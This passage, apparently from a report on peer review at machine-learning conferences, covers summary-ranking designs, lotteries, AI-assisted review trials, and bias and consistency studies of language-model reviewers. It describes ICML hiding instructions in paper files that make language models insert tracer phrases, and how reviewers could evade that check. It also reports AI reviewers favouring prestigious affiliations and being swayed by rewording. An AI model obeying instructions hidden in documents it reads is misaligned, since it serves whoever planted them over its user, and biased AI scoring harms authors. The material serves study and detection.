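This comes to 3.4 hours per submission, compared with 6 for three full reviews of every paper. Authors would also spend about half an hour correcting each summary, raising the total to as much as 3.9 hours. For the 30,709 submissions to NeurIPS in 2026, Arbuzov and colleagues estimate 104,000 hours instead of 184,000.

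In their simulation, the design also selects papers more accurately. It accepts 95.5% of papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%, compared with 74% today. If the review were rerun, 73% of the accepted papers would be accepted again, instead of half. The improvement comes from averaging more judgments per paper. When paper quality is scaled to have a variance of 1, a single review has an error variance of 2.45 in this model. Averaging three reviews reduces that to 2.45 ÷ 3 = 0.82, while averaging twenty judgments reduces it to 2.45 ÷ 20 = 0.12.

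These results depend on the simulation's untested assumption that six minutes with a summary produces the same error as two hours with the whole paper. The margin for error is wide, since twenty summary judgments would still match three full reviews if each judgment were 6.7 times as noisy as a review. When summary rankings are three times as noisy as full reviews, the design still accepts 86% of papers in that group.

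Shared errors are a more serious threat. If a summary hides a gap in a proof, all twenty readers miss it, and only papers that reach the last stage are checked. Most readers of a random set will not be specialists, so they may undervalue the same unfamiliar topics. Averaging does not remove these errors, and the model cannot detect them. Arbuzov and colleagues concede that the design might favour work that is easy to summarise and hard to dispute. Authors could also rank their competitors low, although a conference can prevent this by not letting people rank papers from their own group.

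The best precedent is the ALMA observatory, where astronomers who apply for telescope time rank one another's proposals in sets of ten. Over five rounds and more than 8,000 proposals, their rankings followed the same broad trends as expert panels' rankings. But the observatory also began hiding applicants' names when it introduced this system. Proposals are also short to begin with, while a summary of a finished paper omits most of the paper.

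The savings would leave authors with less feedback. Of every 1,000 papers, 700 would get no written review. They would get only an automated report and, if they reached the second stage, a rough rank. Newcomers could submit freely but would have to serve as readers like everyone else.

A conference could test the main assumption with modest extra effort by collecting summary rankings alongside its normal reviews and checking how well they predict the scores of reviewers who haven't seen them. It could also immediately adopt one small part of the proposal, choosing talks by average review score. In the simulation, a paper in the top 0.5% at NeurIPS would be chosen 66% of the time under this rule, compared with 37% when the chairs choose. However, the chairs may have good reasons to prefer papers of broad interest, and that preference counts as noise in the model.

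### Lotteries for borderline papers

If reviewers cannot tell borderline papers apart, a conference could choose among them by lottery. This would save area chairs' time, make the role of luck explicit, and prevent bias in the final decision. At ICLR 2026, among borderline papers with the same scores, area chairs accepted those without an author from a leading university 2.8 percentage points less often than the rest. A lottery among papers with equal scores would close that gap.

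A lottery cannot correct bias in the scores that determine which papers enter it, and one that covers a wide range of scores wastes information. In the earlier model with three reviewers and a cutoff of 4.0, a lottery could give papers with an average between 3.5 and 4.5 an even chance of acceptance.

| Paper | Chance with a strict cutoff | Chance with the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Quality 4.5 | 81% | 73% |
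| Quality 4.0 | 50% | 50% |
| Quality 4.0, marked down 0.3 points by every reviewer | 30% | 36% |
| Quality 3.5 | 19% | 27% |

The lottery helps the paper that suffers from bias, but it helps the weak paper slightly more and hurts the good one. It would also give people more reason to resubmit weak papers.

A lottery among papers with the same average score avoids most of this loss. In the simulated ICLR 2027, Arbuzov and colleagues found that 17% of papers scored above the cutoff and 21% scored exactly at it. To accept 32%, the conference would have to take 15 of every 21 tied papers. A lottery would lose only what area chairs learn from reading the reviews and papers. Nobody knows how much that is, but a conference could find out by giving tied papers to two area chairs independently. If the chairs agreed no more often than chance, a lottery would lose little.

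No large machine-learning conference appears to have chosen papers by lottery, although ICLR now uses random selection to desk-reject papers above its quotas. In research funding, Fang and Casadevall argued for a modified lottery in 2016, and the Swiss National Science Foundation introduced one for proposals that are good but not outstanding. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2022) developed a statistical method for deciding which of the foundation's proposals are too close to the funding line to separate.

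A funder with a fixed budget has to turn some of those proposals down, but a conference can accept all the tied papers if its venue has room, as NeurIPS said it had in 2025. In the ICLR example, accepting them all would raise the acceptance rate from 32% to 38%.

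## Does AI assistance reduce bias or add new kinds?

Nobody has yet shown that AI assistance makes a conference's decisions fairer. In the two live trials that measured decisions, AI assistance made reviews longer but had no clear effect on which papers were accepted. Researchers have tested AI in place of reviewers only outside the official process, where language models ranked papers about as well as a human reviewer or better. The models also gave higher ratings to papers by authors from famous universities, and different models tended to make the same errors.

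| Use of AI | Where tested | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on a reviewer's draft | ICLR 2025 | No significant change |
| A labelled AI review beside the human ones | AAAI 2026 | Unknown, since every paper got one |
| Help for human reviewers | ICML 2026 | Near zero |
| AI in place of reviewers | Outside live decisions | None yet |

Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, cites an estimate that AI generated about 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026. ICLR allows reviewers to use AI if they disclose it and take responsibility for the review.

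### Feedback on a reviewer's draft

In the mildest use, AI comments only on how a review is written and leaves the judgment to the reviewer. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of five cooperating language models that ICLR tried in 2025. It looked for vague criticism, questions that the submission already answered, and unprofessional remarks. About an hour after a reviewer posted a review, the system sent them private suggestions, which they could ignore. It had no access to the scores, and its designers did not want it to add new criticisms.

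The researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were due to get feedback. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received it, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Revised reviews grew by 80 words on average. Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases. All 100 came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so they show the feedback at its best. The two judges may also have rewarded length, as evaluators did when Goldberg and colleagues padded reviews at NeurIPS.

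Feedback did not significantly affect the average change in scores. ICLR accepted 32.3% of the papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of those with none. Given the size of the groups, the true effect on the acceptance rate could be anywhere from a decrease of a small fraction of a percentage point to an increase of about three percentage points.

The trial did not test for bias, and this kind of feedback seems unlikely to remove any, because a reviewer who undervalues a topic can still write a polite and detailed review. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) later surveyed and interviewed reviewers from the trial and found a tension between efficiency gains and worries about fairness and accountability.

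### A labelled AI review for every paper

AAAI added an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review for its 2026 conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each AI review was clearly labelled, appeared beside at least two human reviews, and contained no score or recommendation. The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluation, correctness and significance in separate stages. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work, and it criticised its own draft before producing the final version. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

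Authors and committee members then filled in 5,834 questionnaires about individual reviews, rating their agreement with statements from −2 to 2.

| Criterion | Advantage of AI reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | +0.49 |
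| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

Respondents chose whether to answer the questionnaires, and they knew which reviews were AI-written. Authors also completed 65% of the questionnaires about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews, and they favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

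The committee members' answers suggest that AI and human reviews catch different things. Of those who responded, 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly.

In a separate test with a similar result, Biswas and colleagues planted 783 faults in published papers, one at a time, and used a language model to judge whether the reviews identified them. The reviewing system found 64% of the faults, compared with 43% for a model simply asked to review the paper. It did best on correctness (76%) and worst on significance (45%). Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw.

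The two NeurIPS committees of 2021 often disagreed because only one had noticed a problem, so an AI check of every paper could reduce this source of noise. AAAI cannot tell whether its AI reviews had this effect, because it had no comparison group. Only 14% of the committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their view of a paper. Withholding the AI review from a random tenth of submissions would have shown whether it affected decisions and for which kinds of papers.

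### Letting reviewers use AI

ICML 2026 did have a comparison group. In surveys of past reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred a ban on AI and about 30% strongly preferred to be allowed it, according to Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*. The organisers therefore adopted two policies:

- The conservative policy banned language models at every stage of reviewing.
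- The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

Authors could insist on the conservative policy, which banned AI use, and did so for 29% of main-track papers. Kim and colleagues made two randomised comparisons among the rest. First, they randomly moved 1,686 papers to the conservative policy and left 15,191 under the permissive one, although some reviewers of the latter papers still worked under the ban. Second, among reviewers who would accept either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed AI, they randomly assigned 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. They then compared the two groups' reviews on the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group.

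| | Papers under the ban | Papers under the permissive policy | Permissive minus ban, same paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | |
| Mean score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | +0.002 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | +0.004 |
| Length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | +199 |
| Area chair's rating of the review (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 |

Permission to use AI made reviews 5.5% to 7% longer and changed little else. The acceptance rates have a margin of error of about two percentage points, so a small effect on decisions remains possible. In the first comparison, reviews by people allowed to use AI were rated slightly higher in quality, but the difference halved once the researchers adjusted for length. The second comparison found no difference in quality. Still, 76% of reviewers who used AI said it had improved their reviews.

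Earlier evidence had suggested a larger effect. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) cites a study of ICLR 2024 in which borderline papers with AI-assisted reviews had higher acceptance rates. Reviewers in that study chose whether to use AI, so the ICML experiment is better evidence of the effect of allowing its use.

### How much does non-compliance matter?

The experiment compared a ban on language models with a policy that allowed some uses, and many reviewers broke the rules under both. In an anonymous survey after the conference, which drew 1,486 responses from reviewers and area chairs, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model. Under the permissive policy, 91.5% reported using one, and 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use, such as asking it for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Reviewers who broke the rules often blamed their workload or unclear boundaries.

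When both groups contain people who use AI, the difference between them understates what AI does. A standard correction is

**effect of using AI = effect of the rule ÷ difference in use between the groups**

The rule's effect on scores was almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of 0.07 points. According to the survey, AI use differed by 91.5 − 22.5 = 69 percentage points, so the margin of error for the effect of using AI is 0.07 ÷ 0.69 = 0.10 points. That would rule out any average effect large enough to matter in practice.

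Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of the reviews through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It classed 48% of reviews as human-written among reviewers randomly assigned to the ban, and 35% among those assigned to the permissive policy. If use is measured by AI-written text, it differed by only 13 percentage points, and the margin grows to more than half a point on the six-point scale. Neither measure is reliable, because survey respondents may hide their use and a detector may count polished text as AI-written. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the choice between these two rules hardly matters on average, but weak evidence about AI-written reviews.

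An average effect near zero can also hide a bias. If AI help raised the scores of conventional papers and lowered those of unusual ones by the same amount, the average would not change. Detecting this would require separate results for different types of paper. The NeurIPS 2026 organisers began a further experiment that randomly assigns volunteers to review without AI, with unrestricted use of it, or with structured help. It should provide more evidence about particular uses of AI.

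Area chairs have had less attention, although they decide the borderline cases. Of the 160 ICML area chairs who answered the survey, 47% had used a language model for that work, and the conference had given them no specific guidance. Most used it to polish text or summarise the reviews, but 8% used it to identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses.

### Names, credentials and writing style

When a language model produces the rating itself, researchers can test it for bias far more thoroughly than they can a person, because it can review the same paper hundreds of times under different names. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026) tested nine models this way on 252 papers from ICLR 2025, half of them accepted and half rejected. They attached an invented author to each paper, from one of eight highly ranked or eight lower-ranked universities, and asked the models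 for reviews. They compared every rating under a higher-ranked university with every rating under a lower-ranked one. The table shows the results for six of the models on the accepted papers.

| Model | Higher-ranked university scored better | Lower-ranked university scored better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% | 7.4% | 67.4% |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7% | 9.8% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 15.3% | 6.2% | 78.5% |
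| Mistral Small | 14.0% | 5.5% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 94.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% | 1.1% | 97.2% |

All nine models favored papers from higher-ranked universities. For QwQ 32B, the researchers also calculated how the ratings would affect decisions. The model would have accepted 21.4% of the papers that ICLR had rejected when the first page listed a higher-ranked university, and 17.5% when it listed a lower-ranked one. It would have rejected 3.2% and 7.9% of the accepted papers, respectively. Changing the university therefore shifted the acceptance rate in each group by about four or five percentage points.

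The researchers argue that models' preferences are stronger than their final ratings show. A model assigns a probability to each possible rating before it outputs one, and the researchers used these probabilities to calculate an expected rating. By this measure, Ministral 8B favoured the higher-ranked university in 69% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 27%. But even a 0.01-point difference in expected rating counts as favouring a university, so these percentages show how often the model favoured each one but not by how much. A conference that used only final ratings would see much less of the effect.

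Every model also gave higher ratings more often to an author with a hundred papers at leading venues than to one with none, and nearly all favoured a senior researcher over an undergraduate. Some models favoured men and others favoured women.

These models are all more than a year old, and most are small by current standards, so current models need separate tests. The 2025 version of the paper also cites work that found little or no affiliation bias in some settings, but *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites a study in which models reviewing economics papers favoured elite institutions, men and well-known economists.

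Conferences can easily remedy an AI reviewer's bias based on authors' names by removing the names from the file. Human reviewers may already have seen the preprint, whereas the organisers control most of what an AI reviewer reads. However, the AAAI system searched the web for related work, which could in principle turn up a preprint with the authors' names on it.

Removing authors' names from a paper does not hide its writing style. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that AI reviewers scored AI-written papers higher than matched papers by people. The researchers then asked two people to judge each of the 15 pairs in which the AI-written paper had the largest lead. They preferred the human-written paper in 17 of 30 judgments and the AI-written one in 10. That difference could be chance, but it does not support the AI reviewers' large preference. *Review Arcade* (2026) found that superficial rewording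 can also raise AI reviewers' ratings.

### How consistent are AI reviewers?

AI reviewers differ widely in leniency. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six of them rated nearly the same set of 150 papers. The most lenient gave an average score of 8.43, close to an accept, and rated 99% of the papers a weak accept or better. The strictest averaged 3.95, a borderline reject, and rated only 7% that highly. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a similar problem with six older OpenAI models. Four of them accepted nearly all of 137 papers from a 2017 conference that had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions.

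Leniency of this kind is easy to correct if one model reads every paper, because it shifts all the scores together. A human reviewer reads about four papers, which is too few to correct for that reviewer's leniency well. But if reviewers privately consult whichever model they like, a paper's score may depend on whether its reviewer uses a lenient one, which adds noise.

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) found that two recent OpenAI models were better at telling accepted ICLR 2026 papers from rejected ones when asked for each paper's percentile rank instead of a rating. In pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, GPT-6 Astra's ratings favored the accepted paper 51% of the time, no better than chance, while its percentiles did so 72% of the time. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figure rose from 49% with ratings to 66% with percentiles.

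The same study compared models with people on ICLR 2027 submissions. It set aside one human reviewer per paper and used the average rating of the other two as the standard. On 99 papers, the percentiles from Claude Opus 5.5 had a correlation of 0.44 with that standard, compared with 0.23 for the ratings of the human reviewer. On 119 papers, the correlations for the two OpenAI models were each 0.17 higher than the human reviewer's. The margin of error for each difference just includes zero, but a current model seems to predict two reviewers' average rating at least as well as a third reviewer does, and its predictions would also reflect any prejudice that the two reviewers share.

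Voss reports on an October 2026 study by Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland that also tested consistency. Models reviewed 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions. The most consistent, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers, while two other OpenAI models did so for only about a third. However, scores stayed within one point for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model.

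Voss considers this a failure at a reviewer's most basic task. That seems too harsh, because giving the same score ten times in a row is a demanding test, and human reviewers' scores for the same paper vary more. At NeurIPS 2014, the random error in those scores had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. A conference could also cheaply run a model ten times and average the results, though averaging cannot remove an error that the model makes every time.

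### Eight models, fewer than three opinions

Different models might correct one another's errors. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports a study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues that tried this with eight models from different developers and 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. The panel agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would.

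A short calculation shows how eight reviews can be worth so little. Suppose that each review has an error variance of 1, and that the errors of any two reviews correlate at *r*. The average of *n* reviews then has an error variance of

***r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n***

If the correlation between the models' errors, *r*, is 0.3, the average of eight AI reviews has 0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 8 = 0.39 times the error variance of a single review, the same as the average of 2.6 reviews with independent errors. Even an unlimited number of models would match only 3.3 such reviews. This assumes that one AI review is about as accurate as one human review. If it is more accurate, the models' errors must overlap more to produce the same result.

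When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human reviewers' ratings. The eight reviews combined also omitted 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had found.

Wei and colleagues then had nine models act as area chairs. When they read the AI reviews, all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers, compared with 5.8% when they read the human reviews. This comparison favours the human reviews, because the conference had based its decision on them. The study also measures agreement with people, who may be wrong, and does not count valid criticisms that only the models made in their favour. Still, shared errors are the main danger in replacing a committee with AI, because a paper that most models misjudge could be rejected by every conference that uses them.

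### Better than expert reviewers?

The strongest case for AI reviews comes from outside computer science conferences. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, used 134 human reviews of 124 papers from a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on scholars' drafts before journal submission. Among authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their reviews as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same anonymous papers, in one version with the experts' instructions and in another with a specially written prompt and web search.

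*AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5, a model from a different company than the AI reviewer, rated the AI reviews above the human ones on every criterion. The AI reviews cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews. Because an AI judge might favor AI prose, the researchers also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and asked former journal editors to judge a sample of pairs. The editors also preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases.

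Earlier comparisons at journals gave mixed results. King and Worthington cite two of them. At BMJ Open, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, while at a cardiology journal, editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. King and Worthington's own study used a newer model and unusually good human reviews, so it is the better guide to what AI can do now.

King and Worthington's study does not conflict with the findings on shared errors, because they asked a different question. The experts were helping authors revise, and the service told them not to focus on whether a paper met a particular journal's standard. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts that AI can help authors revise but thinks that deciding what to publish still needs an accountable editor with human reviewers. King and Worthington did not measure what would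 happen if a whole field relied on AI reviews, which can push every paper towards the same taste even when they give each author better advice than an expert would.

### Do AI reviewers have a political slant?

No published study appears to have tested whether AI reviewers score papers differently based on the papers' political conclusions. The closest is Verma's, which reports that the OpenAI models he studied strongly emphasized benevolence, tolerance of other people's views and independent thinking. He attributes such values to training in which people choose between a model's possible answers. His study doesn't show how a model would treat a paper with an unwelcome result, and the problem with the models in it was that they rated nearly everything favorably.

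The test proposed earlier for human reviewers, with two versions of a paper that differ only in their results, would be much easier to run on models because researchers could repeat each review many times and would not need anyone's consent or private opinions. However, researchers testing a single model could not compare reviewers with opposing views, so they would have to make the two versions as close in quality as possible. The test would be worth running before any conference lets a model's score influence decisions, because a bias in one widely used model would affect every paper in the same direction.

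### Enforcing the ban at ICML

ICML enforced its ban by detecting reviews that contained pasted AI output. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the organisers hid an instruction in each paper's file, invisible to human readers, telling language models to include two particular phrases in their reviews. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, and a person checked every match. The chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban was about 1 in 10,000.

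The check caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. ICML desk-rejected 497 papers as a result, about 2% of all submissions. Those papers had nominated 398 of the 506 as their reciprocal reviewers. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission, so ICML rejected no papers because of them. ICML originally announced that all 506 reviewers were behind the rejections, then corrected the number to 398.

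The method is precise but misses most AI use. It flagged 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban, although more than a fifth of surveyed reviewers admitted breaking the ban. A reviewer could avoid detection by rewording the output or removing the hidden text. The penalty therefore fell on the most careless offenders and their co-authors, who may not have known about the violation.

### Screening position papers for AI-written text

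The NeurIPS position-paper track used a detector on the submissions themselves. Its 2026 rules required people to write the papers and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. NeurIPS ran every submission through Pangram, which divides a text into short passages and reports the share that it classes as AI-generated. The chairs chose passages of about 100 words and set these thresholds:

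| Share of passages flagged | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Desk rejection | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had another desk rejection, or several solo papers with at least one above this level | Desk rejection | 79 |
| 50% or more | Authors denied using AI or did not declare it | Desk rejection | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None of the above | Request for evidence | 123 |

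The 178 rejected papers made up 18.4% of submissions, and their authors normally had no right of appeal. The other 123 papers could avoid rejection if their authors produced a version history showing that the ideas predated the AI's edits and that people had checked the result.

Critics and defenders of detectors disagree mainly about what counts as a false positive. The chairs cite audits in which the detector Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of human texts. They also ran it on 159 papers from 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and it flagged less than half of the text in each. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Saha and colleagues, which covered five detectors and 50,156 reviews and found that the detectors often classed human-written reviews as AI-written when a model had only polished them. Kim and colleagues also warn that even a low error rate would produce hundreds of wrongful accusations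 at the scale of a conference.

Both findings can be true, since a detector may classify untouched human writing correctly and still misclassify polished writing. Polishing matters here because the rules allowed it. The chairs tested Pangram on permitted edits to passages from ten papers, and it flagged none of them. With only ten trials, the true error rate for a given type of edit could still be as high as 26%. The thresholds add some protection because a paper had to have most of its passages flagged, but an author who polished every paragraph in the same way could trigger the same error throughout.

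Any such errors would probably affect researchers who write in a second language more than others. They have more reason to have a model polish their English, so a detector that mistakes polishing for writing would get their papers rejected more often. The chairs could check for this by comparing how often the 123 appeals succeeded for authors from English-speaking countries and for those from elsewhere, although this would not test the 178 papers rejected outright.
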